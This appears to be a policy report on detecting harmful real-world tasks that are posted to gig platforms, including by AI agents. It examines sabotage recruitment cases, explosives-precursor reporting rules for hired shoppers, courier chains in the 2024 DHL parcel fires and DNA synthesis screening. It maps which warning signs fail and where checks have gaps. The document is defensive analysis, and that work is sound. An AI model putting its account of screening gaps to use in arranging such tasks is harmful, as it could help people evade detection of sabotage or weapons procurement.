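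**Contact in private messages.** Telegram accounts for the vast majority of online recruitment, according to the Estonian think tank ICDS (2025). Recruits typically saw a public advertisement and opened a private chat, so they weren't leaving a marketplace. The nearest equivalent on a gig platform is a requester who asks the worker to continue the conversation elsewhere. Customers also do this for ordinary reasons, such as a broken doorbell being easier to explain by phone, and some want to avoid the platform's fee. The platform can see the request to move but not what follows.

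Cryptocurrency was the most common payment method in RUSI's cases, but handlers also used cash, ordinary bank accounts and goods. Laken Pavan, a Canadian teenager who did reconnaissance in Poland in 2024, received roughly $600 in Bitcoin. Many freelancers also choose cryptocurrency because their banks are slow or charge high fees for foreign transfers. It is a weaker warning sign on platforms where lawful requesters often pay with it. If 90% of harmful tasks and 3% of lawful ones involved cryptocurrency, it would be 30 times as common among harmful tasks. If half of the lawful tasks involved it, it would be only 1.8 times as common.

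A pattern across payments is a better warning sign than the currency used. In a case that RUSI attributes to Russian military intelligence, three saboteurs in Europe each received around $1,000 in a dollar-linked cryptocurrency, and analysts traced all three payments to a single broker's wallet. A platform or payment firm could notice one payer behind several apparently unrelated jobs, even without knowing what any of the jobs was for. However, an agency that books errands for many clients would look similar. RUSI adds that the authorities usually identify a handler's wallet only after an arrest.

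Handlers who never meet their recruits need evidence that the work was done. The London arsonists filmed their fire, and Telegram channels in Britain offered £100 for videos of vandalism against mosques. After the arson attempts in Lithuania, the network sent a separate person to assess the damage. Couriers also photograph parcels on doorsteps as proof of delivery, and RentAHuman's whole payment system relies on this kind of proof, so what a requester wants photographed matters more than the request for a photograph. A delivery photograph needs to show the parcel and the door. The delivery does not explain why a requester would also want pictures of the cameras, guards and side entrances.

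The last sign, a refusal to explain the purpose, has the weakest support in these cases. Lrytas' *Šnipų žaidimai keičiasi* (2026), a Lithuanian article about an investigation by European public broadcasters, says that recruits receive single tasks and often don't fully know whom they serve. But the recruiter in the OCCRP test was blunt, and other handlers lied instead of staying silent. ICCT describes one who offered a reward in a white supremacist group for burning a house, falsely claiming that people of colour lived there. Some recruiters turned the work into a game for young people, with challenges such as collecting information or delivering items. A worker who asks for a reason may therefore get a convincing one. An honest client may also refuse to be named, for example when a company pays a mystery shopper to pose as a customer and report on the service.

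### Premise Data and paid observation

Observation tasks are hard to judge, as the case of Premise Data shows. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2021 that this San Francisco company used a phone app to pay people, many in developing countries, for small jobs such as taking photographs, counting cash machines and noting food prices. About half of its clients were businesses, but it had also begun working for the US military and foreign governments. A contributor could complete a task without knowing it was for a military client.

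In tasks on the Premise app, as in the early stages of sabotage recruitment, a stranger offers a small payment for a photograph of a place, wants the picture as proof and does not reveal the client. A rule that flagged this combination would flag both Premise's price surveys and a saboteur's reconnaissance. In early 2022, as Russian forces invaded, Ukraine's military publicly accused the app of helping Russia collect information, which the company denied.

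It is unclear whether such a flag is a false positive. A survey for the US military is lawful in the United States, but the country where a contributor takes the photographs might regard it as spying. Suspicious tasking, as defined earlier, concerns serious crime, and the two governments could disagree about whether the survey is one.

Repeated tasks at one location may help to distinguish preparation for an attack from a commercial survey. A company that studies food prices needs many similar shops and rarely cares about any one of them, whereas someone planning an attack may keep returning to one building to study its entrances and routines. This test works only if the platform can compare tasks by location, and it would miss someone who was mapping a whole supply route. Knowing the client is more reliable. A firm that has a contract with each client can answer a question about a task in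 minutes, but an open marketplace that requires only an email address cannot.

### What carries over to gig platforms

RUSI uses "gig economy" as an analogy for the recruitment model. The recruiters it describes used Telegram, Viber, Instagram and gaming communities, where they could discuss crimes fairly openly. A requester who did that on Taskrabbit or RentAHuman would visibly break the rules, so a planner there would more likely post a task like the Stuttgart parcel job. Screening for violent language would therefore catch recruiters like "Privet Bot" but miss those who need unwitting workers.

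Signs based on how tasks relate to each other should transfer better to AI-directed tasks. Schuurman found that the Russian networks were strongly hierarchical, with intelligence officers working through handlers and intermediaries. Polish prosecutors have charged one man with coordinating at least 30 operatives, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland is primary focus of Russian sabotage finds international report* (2026). When so many jobs lead back to one person, a shared account, payment source or target can connect them. AI agents would not remove this weakness, because someone still has to pay the workers and collect the results.

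The known cases also over-represent people who were caught. Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, told a public panel in 2024 that the criminals Russia hires are unreliable and not very professional, and that the authorities usually catch them. If careless plots are easier to solve, the list of warning signs partly reflects the mistakes careless plotters make. The Moscow Times opinion piece similarly argues that attention to failed recruits distracts from unidentified ones who are moving on to harder tasks. Screening based on these cases could still prevent real attacks, because careless plotters also burn down warehouses, but it may not work as well against more careful ones.

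An Estonian security expert told OCCRP that mass recruitment over social media was "trash fishing", with a low success rate and minimal cost. But a person still had to write to each recruit, which has limited the recruiters so far. The person behind "Privet Bot" was brisk and sometimes rude. A language model could hold many such conversations at once and stay polite in all of them. That would probably mean more recruitment attempts, and it would make a clumsy or hostile manner less useful as a warning sign.

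In the Stuttgart case, almost all the suspicious behaviour came from Yevhen B., who would have been the requester on a gig platform. Checks on the workers would have shown two people doing a lawful errand, so it is better to check the requester's account, including its other tasks and the source of its money.

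## Purchases made by hired shoppers

When a requester pays someone to buy goods in a shop, the shop deals only with the worker. Sellers of some chemical products are legally required to notice and report suspicious purchases, and Europe had such rules years before AI agents could hire people. These rules are the closest existing model for detecting harmful shopping errands, but they work best when the person making the purchase knows what the goods are for.

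### How the EU rules work

An explosives precursor is a chemical product with ordinary uses that someone could also use to make a homemade bomb. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) has governed sales of these products across the EU since February 2021. Private buyers cannot have "restricted" precursors unless their country runs a licensing scheme. Most member states ban them for private buyers, according to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025), but some, such as Denmark and Sweden, issue licences. The broader term "regulated" precursors also covers products that anyone may buy, though sellers must report suspicious purchases.

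Anyone who puts regulated precursors on the market, from a manufacturer to a hardware shop, is an "economic operator" and must report suspicious transactions to a national contact point that is open day and night. The duty covers attempted and completed purchases by both businesses and private customers. Sellers may refuse a suspicious sale but do not have to. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2020) explain that staff who feel threatened can complete the sale and report it afterwards.

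The legal test is whether there are "reasonable grounds", taking all relevant factors into account, for suspecting that someone intends to use the product to make explosives illegally. The Regulation asks sellers to consider in particular whether the customer:

- appears unclear about the intended use
- is unfamiliar with that use or cannot explain it plausibly
- wants quantities, combinations or concentrations that are uncommon for legitimate use
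- is unwilling to prove their identity, address or, where relevant, professional status
- insists on an unusual method of payment, such as a large amount of cash.

Other signs in the Commission's guidelines include nervousness, unusual delivery requests and refusing a weaker product that would do the job. The Commission shares another part of the guidance only with an expert committee. A single sign should make staff more attentive, and in some cases it is enough for a report, but it doesn't automatically require one.

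Sellers must report a transaction within 24 hours of concluding that it is suspicious. The deadline does not run from the sale, so it never applies to a seller who does not become suspicious. A hired shopper could have handed over the goods long before a report arrives. The report may still help because, according to the Regulation's recitals, criminals may make and use explosives long after buying the ingredients. For the same reason, sellers must keep records of restricted sales for 18 months.

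Online marketplaces have the same duty to detect and report as the sellers who use them. They must also inform those sellers about the rules and help them check buyers, for instance with tools for verifying licences. The recitals describe marketplaces as "mere intermediaries", so they do not have to check buyers' identities themselves. They have no general duty to monitor their services, and they are not liable under the Regulation for transactions they miss despite having reasonable detection procedures. The Commission suggests these procedures could include automated searches for product names, linking multiple purchases by the same customer, and regular reviews of past sales. Trained staff should check what the software finds.

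### Great Britain and the United States

Great Britain's *Poisons Act 1972* lists almost the same five signs, but it also covers poisons, and sellers must report a poisons transaction if they have reasonable grounds to suspect any illicit use. *The Control of Explosives Precursors and Poisons Regulations 2023* introduced the 24-hour deadline and required online marketplaces to identify and report suspicious transactions. Reports must include any information the seller or marketplace holds that could help identify the customer. Northern Ireland has followed the EU Regulation since 2021 (Northern Ireland Office, 2025).

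Sellers can report suspicious activity through an online form or a hotline that is open all day, according to the Home Office's *Report suspicious chemical activity*. In *Supplying explosives precursors and poisons* (2024), the Home Office advises sellers to report even if they are not sure. In England and Wales, a seller who fails to report a suspicious transaction risks up to three months in prison.

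The EU rules apply to any seller supplying customers in the EU, wherever the seller is based. The minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in the written answer *Poisons* (2025) that the British reporting duty applies only to retailers in Great Britain, though border officers can seize suspicious imports.

The main federal chemical security programme in the United States, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, dealt mostly with sites that held dangerous chemicals. Congress let it expire in July 2023. Reviving it would not give shops a general duty to report suspicious purchases by the public, as European rules do, because it never included one. Federal agencies have mainly relied on retailers to report voluntarily.

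### Evidence that sellers' reports work

A voluntary report led to one of the clearest successes. In February 2011, a chemical supplier in North Carolina told the FBI about an order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas. According to the US Justice Department, he had arranged for a freight company to hold the goods, and that company contacted the police. When the supplier asked about the order, he said it was for personal research off campus. The FBI arrested him later that month, and a jury convicted him in 2012 of attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction.

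The case shows that a supplier's questions can expose a plot, but not how often they do. The buyer also knew the purpose of the purchase and had to invent an answer. If he had sent a hired shopper to a shop counter, staff would have asked the same question of someone who had nothing to hide.

The European evidence is less clear. Sellers in the EU have had to report suspicious transactions since 2014, at first under less strict rules than the current ones. The Commission lists five attacks between 2015 and 2019 in which terrorists used homemade explosives, including those in Paris, Brussels and Manchester. The recitals of the Regulation that replaced the earlier rules state that those rules helped but "have not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring explosives precursors". The list of attacks omits any plots that sellers' reports stopped, so it cannot show whether reporting works.

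Figures on reports would help, especially alongside results from test purchases, in which an inspector poses as a customer. The Commission adopted a programme in June 2020 to collect data on the current Regulation, but its public page gives neither the number of reports nor the share that concerned real plots. The Home Office's guidance for sellers gives no such figures either.

Reviews in the EU and Britain may produce more evidence. The European Commission held a public consultation on the Regulation from March to June 2025 as part of an evaluation, and was still reviewing the law in February 2026, according to its counter-terrorism agenda. In Britain, a March 2026 update to *Supplying explosives precursors and poisons* (2026) invited businesses to take part in research on how the 2023 changes work in practice. The government must publish its first review of those changes before October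 2028.

The British Retail Consortium's *Amendment to the Poisons Act 1972 retail sector response* says that in some shops, a prompt on the till alerts a supervisor to the sale of a listed product. This is sensible because cashiers don't have to remember which products are on the list. But the Consortium warned that a report including customer data would often involve more than one employee, and asked how the 24-hour rule applies when a shop notices something on a Friday evening. The Home Office had explained in its *Consultation paper* (2022) that it wanted customer data because better reports would be easier to act on.

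### What a hired shopper changes

A buyer's inability to explain a purchase is a useful sign only because most honest buyers can explain theirs. Suppose, for illustration, that 50% of people making harmful purchases and 2% of those making lawful ones cannot give a plausible reason. The sign would be 25 times as common among harmful purchases. If all the buyers were hired shoppers working from a list, the figures might be 70% and 50%, and the sign would be only 1.4 times as common. A shop that still reported every buyer who couldn't explain a purchase would report many honest workers and learn very little about which purchases were harmful.

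Staff could also make the opposite mistake and accept "I'm collecting this for someone else" as a sufficient answer. It truthfully explains why the shopper doesn't know the purpose of the purchase, but it doesn't explain the purchase itself. Staff who hear it every day from delivery app workers may stop asking further questions.

An unwitting worker has no reason to hide who they are and may willingly show a passport, but the identity check then identifies the worker and not the requester. Police following up a report would start with someone who knows very little, although the task on the worker's phone should lead them to the requester's account. Workers normally pay for purchases and claim the money back, and only the platform or its payment firm can see who funded them.

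Some of the additional signs are weak for the same reason. A hired shopper is rarely the shop's regular type of customer, and may turn down a substitute only because nobody authorised one. The Commission warns that sellers must not apply the signs in a discriminatory way. This matters here because a shop that treated unfamiliarity as evidence of guilt would mostly penalise people for doing an unfamiliar job.

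An unusual quantity or combination of products remains informative when someone is shopping for another person, because it doesn't depend on what the shopper knows. Sellers should therefore give it more weight in these cases. A platform could also compare several shopping tasks from one requester, whereas each shop can see only its own sales.

The rules on restricted precursors already cover people who buy on another's behalf. The Commission says that anyone buying or collecting for an employer should be able to show confirmation that the employer authorised it. It gives the example of a university student who knows the institution's address and tax number and understands the product, but probably has no authority to buy it. When a private licence holder orders a restricted precursor for delivery, the courier may hand it only to the licence holder.

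In Britain, a company buying a regulated explosives precursor, the closest British equivalent of a restricted one, must name an individual authorised to acquire it and provide that person's photographic identification. An AI agent has no such identification, so the company must name a human even if software placed the order. If sellers follow these rules, a hired shopper with only a list should be unable to buy the product. For the other listed products, sellers have to rely on their own judgement, which is harder when the shopper knows little about the purchase.

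### Whether gig platforms must report

The platform has information the shop lacks, including the original instruction and a way to contact the requester. Whether the platform has a duty to report depends on how the law defines an online marketplace.

Under the EU Regulation, an online marketplace is an intermediary service that lets economic operators and their customers conclude transactions in regulated precursors "via online sales or service contracts". A delivery app through which shops sell their own stock would fit this definition if the stock included such products. An errand platform is different because it arranges only the worker's labour, and the worker buys the goods in a shop that may have no connection with the platform.

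The Regulation is more naturally read as excluding ordinary errand platforms. An economic operator must make precursors available "on the market", which is an odd description of someone running a single errand. But it can be argued that these platforms are included. The definition of a covered platform mentions service contracts, and the Regulation treats any supply as "making available", even one that is free of charge. A worker who hands a product to the requester has arguably supplied it under a service contract made on the platform. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

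The British definition of a marketplace covers any software, including a website or an app, through which people other than the operator can sell goods. A platform that offers only labour would probably fall outside it. One that also lets users sell goods would be a marketplace, but its duty would cover sales that suppliers make through the platform, not a worker's purchases at an unrelated shop.

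A shop may therefore have to report a confused shopper, while the platform that holds the instruction has no duty under the same law. A platform in the EU could still have to report suspected threats to life under the Digital Services Act, but an ordinary shopping list would rarely raise that suspicion, even if it included a listed product.

The EU and British reviews could close this gap. A narrow duty could require platforms to confirm who a purchase is for only when a task asks a worker to buy a listed product. It would not need to cover most tasks to collect goods already ordered and paid for, since the seller has already dealt with the customer and can question them directly.

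The EU is considering tougher marketplace rules for chemicals used to make illegal drugs. Two European Parliament committees backed a draft by 85 votes to four in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026). The draft would make marketplaces verify sellers' authorisations before their listings go live. This would not help with hired shoppers, because a shopping errand has no seller's listing to verify.

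### One question for a farm's shopper

Suppose a farmer's van breaks down during the sowing season, so she posts a task asking someone to fetch supplies from an agricultural merchant. One item is a regulated precursor. The worker has never been to the merchant, doesn't know what the product is for or how to handle it, and won't accept a substitute. The purchase is ordinary, but it shows several of the published signs. The Regulation recognises farming as a professional activity whatever the size of the farm.

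The merchant can ask the worker which business the purchase is for and who there can confirm it. The worker can answer this from the task description, whereas they won't know what the product is for. If the business is a farm, the merchant can then call the farmer, using the number in the merchant's own records, and ask whether she wanted these goods and sent this person.

If the product is restricted, the merchant may have to check anyway. A seller in the EU who has verified a business customer within the past year does not have to repeat the check unless the new transaction differs significantly. The Commission gives a change in delivery method as one example, and a stranger collecting the goods for the first time is arguably such a change. The worker would also need to show that the farm had authorised the collection.

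Staff would need longer to clear a film crew, which may be a one-off customer with no record at the shop. They would have to find the production company's number independently and decide whether the product makes sense for a film. A confirmation from either customer would explain why the worker knows little about the purchase, but it would not explain an unusual quantity or combination of products, which staff would still have to judge.

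When a requester posts a task, the platform could ask the same question and pass the answer to the worker. An AI agent posting for the farm would have to name a person the merchant could call. If that person had never heard of the order, the merchant could tell the police that the claim was false and which platform it came from, which would help them far more than a description of a confused shopper.

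## Couriers, parcels and handovers between strangers

A courier chain is a delivery split among people who know neither the sender nor the final recipient. Each courier gets a pick-up point, a drop-off point and some instructions, often from someone they have never met. A merchant can question a hired shopper at the counter, but when one courier leaves a bag somewhere for another to pick up, no merchant is there to ask questions.

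Ordinary parcels also pass between strangers, but a parcel company takes the names of the sender and recipient and logs each transfer, so it can reconstruct the route afterwards. In a courier chain, only the person giving the instructions knows the whole route, and each courier could tell the police about one leg at most. In reshipping, a long-established example, someone takes a job receiving parcels at home and posting them on, often without knowing that thieves bought the goods with stolen card details.

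### The 2024 parcel fires

On 19 July 2024, according to Lithuanian prosecutors, a man sent four parcels containing incendiary devices from Vilnius, two to Britain with DHL and two to Poland with DPD. One caught fire at Leipzig airport early the next morning, shortly before it was due to go onto a plane. Another burned in a lorry in Poland, and a third in a DHL warehouse in Birmingham. The fourth device failed, and officers seized it. The prosecutors' statement appears on the website of VSD, Lithuania's State Security Department.

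Philippe Bauer, a DHL security director, told the Vilnius court in August 2026 that the plane at Leipzig should have left at 5:30 and that the device went off at 5:43. "We were lucky that the plane was late," he said, according to BNS's *Nagrinėjant padegamųjų siuntų bylą apklaustas vienas DHL vadovų* (2026). He admitted that DHL's safeguards at the time were insufficient, since X-ray screening had not revealed the devices.

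DHL's records were much more useful after the fire, because the company logs each parcel's exact position in a container. Once investigators know where a fire started, they can identify the parcels there. The container at Leipzig held 140 parcels. DHL traced both of its burned parcels back to Vilnius and gave the information to Lithuania.

No company had a record of how the devices had reached Vilnius. The prosecutors said the organisers had divided the transport, handovers and hiding of materials among people who mostly had no connection with one another. Reconstructing that route took a joint team from five countries. By March 2026, the team had identified 22 suspects, according to *Joint investigation team disrupts group using self-igniting parcels for terrorist attacks* (2026), a press release from Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors.

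Polish prosecutors have indicted five people. Another five have been on trial in Vilnius since 17 April 2026 (Blackburn, *Trial of five men accused of sending exploding parcels for Russia*, 2026). In September, the court watched a video of a forklift removing a burning shipment from a warehouse (Daily Baltic, *Court begins reviewing recordings in DHL incendiary parcel case*, 2026). The trial was still under way in October. Prosecutors describe the Vilnius defendants as perpetrators and intermediaries and say that Russian military intelligence organised the attacks. All five deny the charges.

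### What the couriers said they knew

Vasilijus Kovačas told the court that an acquaintance had asked him to collect a parcel from a locker in Riga and take it to Vilnius. He said he did this unpaid, as a favour, and didn't know what was inside. He testified that the recipients had already left when he arrived, so he put the parcel in a designated spot, and it later disappeared (The Baltic Times, *Vilnius court continues hearing in terrorism trial over incendiary device shipments*, 2026).

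Another defendant, Daniilas Jencius, described something closer to gig work. He had moved to Kaliningrad to be with his sick mother and advertised online for extra work, planning to use his Lithuanian and Russian citizenship to carry goods between the two countries. A man who called himself Tomas answered and paid him 50,000 roubles, about €500, to hide some SIM cards in Lithuania. On the next trip, for the same pay, Jencius collected a bag of creams and other consumer goods from a warehouse. Tomas told him by phone to clean the items, photograph them and leave the bag in some bushes in a park.

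Jencius said he realised the work was illegal but thought it was a minor offence, perhaps involving drugs. He testified that he needed the money because he was his family's only earner, Lrytas reported in *Kaltinamasis padegamųjų DHL siuntų byloje* (2026). The prosecutor told BNS that the creams were connected to the fires, but that the investigation had not established what the SIM cards were for.

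Both men have an obvious reason to play down what they knew, and the court has not yet decided whether to believe them. Jencius's account is somewhat more credible because part of it counts against him. If it is true, he suspected a crime but was badly wrong about which one. If he had reported his suspicion at the time, he would probably have reported drugs. A platform that received such a report would need to investigate the requester and the delivery without assuming the worker had identified the right crime.

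An earlier leg had a more ordinary cover story. LRT's *How Vilnius became the hub of GRU’s parcel bomb plot* (2025), which summarises an investigation by journalists from several countries, describes how a former Soviet submarine commander used old naval contacts to get some of the goods, disguised as deliveries for relatives, to Vilnius. Many families with members in different countries send parcels this way.

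### The killing of Loletha Hall

Fraudsters who phone elderly people and demand cash use couriers in a simpler way, since they need only one unwitting driver to carry the money from the victim to them.

On 25 March 2024, Uber driver Loletha Hall, aged 61, went to William Brock's home in Clark County, Ohio, to collect a package. A scammer had threatened Brock by phone and demanded $12,000, supposedly to get a relative out of jail. Brock assumed Hall was part of the plot and shot her six times. According to Fortune (2024), the sheriff's office said Hall had made no threats or demands, "other than to ask about the package she was sent to retrieve".

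In January 2026, a jury took less than two hours to convict Brock of murder, felonious assault and kidnapping, according to Law & Crime. The judge sentenced him to 21 years to life (Dayton Daily News, *83-year-old man gets 21 years to life for murder of Uber driver*, 2026). Newsday reported that the same scammer had deceived both Brock and Hall.

Scammers had used drivers this way before. In April 2021, the sheriff of Volusia County, Florida, released a video of an Uber driver handing over $17,500 that belonged to a 78-year-old woman. The driver cooperated with detectives and was not charged, according to WINK News' *Updated grandparents scam involves Uber drivers* (2021). Krebs on Security's *Scammers Sent Uber to Take Elderly Lady to the Bank* (2022) mentions that Tampa police were investigating a similar case from December 2021. Uber therefore had reason to know about the danger to victims'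 savings well before Hall's death. The danger to drivers was harder to foresee, although an armed and frightened householder is a realistic possibility in the United States.

### How police catch scam couriers

In Parma, another Ohio city, relatives of victims alert the police to a pick-up. Officers stop the driver on arrival, ask for whatever information the scammer provided and follow the driver to the drop-off point. Police spokesman Scott Traxler described this method in News 5 Cleveland's *Consumer warning watch out for scammers sending couriers to your door* and said it had led to arrests. Investigators believe the suspects belong to a network operating in three states, according to Hoodline's *Parma cops sound alarm on Uber cash grab scam hitting doorsteps* (2026).

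The method works because the driver is innocent and can help the police by completing the delivery under their observation, whereas an accomplice could warn the others. It also depends on a relative discovering the scam in time. Hoodline refers to "several" intercepted pick-ups, but we can't calculate a detection rate without knowing how many pick-ups succeeded.

Carriers and platforms can look for four signs in their own records without waiting for a relative to call. Each sign also has innocent explanations.

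**The sender and the payer are different people.** Jelena Guseva, the partner of one of the Vilnius defendants, testified that an acquaintance from Russia had asked the defendant to send a parcel from Estonia to Latvia. She thought the acquaintance had probably sent it himself and she had only paid for the shipping. She couldn't remember the recipient's name. A carrier might notice that the sender and payer differ, but this is also common with gifts and company parcels. It also happens when someone buys a second-hand lamp online and pays a courier to collect it from the seller's house. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence unless the person at the pick-up address doesn't know who ordered the courier.

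Repeated pick-ups can connect accounts that otherwise look unrelated. If couriers collect packages from several elderly people's homes for different accounts and take them all to one address, the platform has good reason to look at that address. The same applies to reshipping, where one home receives parcels in many names and sends them on. A laundry or phone repair shop would also receive items from many homes, but the platform can look up the business and call it.

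**Handover to nobody in particular** looks like the most informative of the four. Couriers often leave parcels on doorsteps, but the household can complain if one goes missing. A bag left in a park's bushes has no such recipient. Treasure hunts are a lawful exception that an organiser can easily explain. Parcel lockers are a harder case because they are designed for unattended handovers, but the locker company should know who booked the compartment and when someone opened it.

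A change of destination means little by itself, because honest customers mistype addresses and go out unexpectedly. Jencius said he was first told to bury the SIM cards in a cemetery and then, when he couldn't find the grave, was told by phone to bury them at a zoo. Neither place had anyone to receive a delivery, which was more suspicious than the change itself. A platform could reasonably ignore a change from one flat to another but ask about a change from a flat to a patch of woodland.

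Handovers between strangers also fail often, which gives defenders more chances to detect them. LRT reports that the parcel attack was meant to happen in June 2024, but the courier got lost in a new apartment complex and couldn't find the flat where the devices were. On a gig platform, a failure like that would probably lead to messages, a complaint or a second job for the same pick-up. A support worker who looked into it might be the first person at the platform to read the instructions closely.

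### Parcel rules and their limits

Delivery services can restrict what people send, check who is sending it and let couriers refuse jobs. A list of prohibited items, like Taskrabbit's, works when a courier can recognise the item. It would have done little in the Vilnius case, where the devices were hidden among ordinary goods and Jencius handled a bag of creams without recognising their purpose. A ban on sending cash might help more against phone scams, if someone tells the victim about it.

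Sender checks failed in that case as well. According to the indictment, the man who posted the four parcels used false identity details, so the carriers had the wrong name. Comparing the sender's identity document with an official record, and its photograph with the sender, is a stronger check than only recording a name. It is also slower, and a carrier would have to apply it to a very large number of people sending ordinary parcels.

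Uber's community guidelines forbid account sharing and require delivery people to complete every part of a delivery themselves, except where local law allows a substitute. This helps investigators because the person named in the records should be the person who carried the package, but it does not establish who ordered the delivery or why.

Taskrabbit lets workers stop when they feel unsafe, but this right to refuse protects them only if they have some reason to use it. Hall had accepted what looked like a normal pick-up, and Brock had a gun by the time she could see the danger.

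After her death, Uber helped investigators and banned the account that had ordered the pick-up, Fortune reported. Both steps were necessary, but banning an account deals with only one scammer, after the harm is done. The Parma warning in June 2026 shows that scammers in the same state were still getting drivers to collect cash more than two years after the killing.

A cheap precaution would be a notice for drivers to show at the door, explaining that they work through an app, don't know the caller and must not collect cash. Some victims would still hand over the money, because the scammer is on the phone and sounds convincing, but the notice might persuade them that the driver is not a robber. Drivers would have to show it at every package pick-up from a private home, since they can't tell which ones are scams, so most customers would see it unnecessarily.

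Parcel carriers made broader changes after the fires. By September 2024, DHL's Lithuanian branch had updated its security procedures on the recommendation of European authorities (Samoškaitė, 2024). RUSI adds that cargo operators and aviation authorities introduced stricter security protocols. The public can't judge how well these measures work, though there are good reasons not to publish the details. The measures apply mainly once a parcel enters a carrier's network, and the devices reached Vilnius through lockers, warehouses and favours between acquaintances.

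### Chains that cross several platforms

Suppose a chain has five legs, each posted as a separate delivery job, with four handovers between them. A platform can recognise a handover only if it has both the job that ends there and the job that starts there. If the legs fall at random across three equally popular platforms, each handover has a one in three chance of meeting this condition. Without comparing jobs, the platforms could recognise an average total of 4 × 1/3, or about 1.3, of the four handovers. For *n* legs and *k* platforms, the average is (*n* − 1)/*k*. If the platforms could compare jobs, they could in principle recognise all four.

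The real benefit would be smaller. Some legs might not involve a platform, like Kovačas's trip from Riga, and matching jobs by place and time would produce many coincidental matches at a busy railway station. The calculation also assumes that each platform looks for connections in its own data, which it may not do. The Markup's *When drivers are attacked Uber leaves police waiting for help* (2022) describes a case in St Louis in which detectives investigating the shooting of a driver used search warrants to trace earlier carjackings of Uber drivers to one account under a false name. Uber held the records that connected the carjackings, so it could have found the link without data from other companies.

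The parcel investigation gives some evidence that sharing information can help. By exchanging data and comparing cases, the joint team discovered that the group had sent two test parcels to the United States and Canada, which helped investigators find two more in Amsterdam. Polish prosecutors said the test shipments from Warsaw were meant to check routes and transit times, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland charges five over plot to send explosive courier packages* (2026). A test parcel is very hard for one carrier to recognise, because businesses also send parcels to time deliveries. These parcels became suspicious once investigators could connect them to the people behind the fires, but they did so after the attacks, using police powers that delivery companies don't have.

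Companies would have to share much less than the police did. EU data protection law requires a legal ground for sharing personal data. Preventing fraud can be one, but a shared database of everyone's deliveries would be very hard to justify. A narrower arrangement could cover only jobs that a platform had already flagged. That platform would send the others a coded version of the drop-off point and time, without names, and ask whether any of their jobs started there soon afterwards. If one did, staff at both companies could review the two jobs and, if they still looked suspicious, each company could give its own records to the police.

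Even this would miss a chain in which no single leg looked odd enough to flag. If an AI agent had arranged the deliveries, its operator's logs might still show every leg. *DHL padegamųjų siuntų byla* (kl.lt, 2026) reports that the Vilnius court has heard a recording in which someone urges others to delete their messages. Couriers and organisers can delete the messages on their own phones, but after an attack investigators could still recover the instructions if the platform or the agent's operator had kept a copy.

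## Laboratory errands and orders for biological materials

A courier can carry a box from a laboratory supplier like any other parcel, but the supplier has often checked the order and the buyer before shipping it. A laboratory errand is a paid task in which a worker receives or forwards a laboratory shipment, places an order in their own name for someone else, or does bench work for a remote client. Most of these errands are probably routine. For example, a travelling founder may need someone to put a cold delivery in a freezer, or a small company without a laboratory may pay a freelance biologist to repeat an experiment.

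Companies that make DNA to order have the best-developed checks. A researcher sends a sequence, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. Involving a gig platform is worthwhile only if it can see information that is hidden from the supplier.

### Two checks on a DNA order

In sequence screening, software compares the requested sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. In customer screening, the supplier checks who is buying, whether they belong to the organisation they name, and whether they have a legitimate use for the product.

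A match on the list isn't enough reason to refuse an order, because people who develop vaccines or diagnostic tests need some of the same sequences. The supplier then has to use the customer check to decide whether this customer should have the product.

When a worker places an order for a stranger, the supplier checks the worker and learns nothing about the stranger. Sequence screening still works, because the sequence is the same whoever's name is on the order. The gap in the customer check matters most for orders that have matched the screening list, since the customer's identity and purpose decide the outcome of those orders.

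However, most people on an errand platform would make poor intermediaries. Almost anyone can buy items from a shop, but a supplier's customer check should immediately reject a worker who has no scientific employer and wants a listed sequence delivered to a flat. Platforms should therefore look most closely at tasks that seek a worker with laboratory access.

### The rules in late 2026

Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to the mid-2000s, when private groups developed screening software for DNA manufacturers. In 2009, industry leaders formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members adopt a common protocol. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, the protocol covers the two checks,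 record keeping and the referral of problematic orders to the authorities.

The United States still has no federal law requiring every supplier to screen orders. Instead, the White House issued a national policy on 5 November 2026 that applies to anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research. They will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), to be certified a supplier must put orders through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Recipients who violate the policy can lose their funding immediately and be excluded from federal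 funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy replaces a 2024 framework that relied mainly on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. The government will now also publish a list of approved suppliers, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from the research compliance training provider CITI Program.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a future administration could revise it. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into one law that covers every supplier. Much of the industry also supports mandatory screening. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis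 Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes the letter, which FAI, a think tank, helped to organise.

California's governor signed a law on 30 September 2026 that bars suppliers from making screened DNA in the state, or selling it to customers there, unless they follow the 2024 federal framework and publicly attest to doing so. *AB 1864* (GovBuddy, 2026) turns each "should" in the framework into a requirement and lets the state's attorney general seek up to $5,000 for each day of a violation. But the law recognises only the 2024 version, which the White House replaced five weeks after the signing. A company that sells to federally funded laboratories in California will probably have to satisfy both sets of rules.

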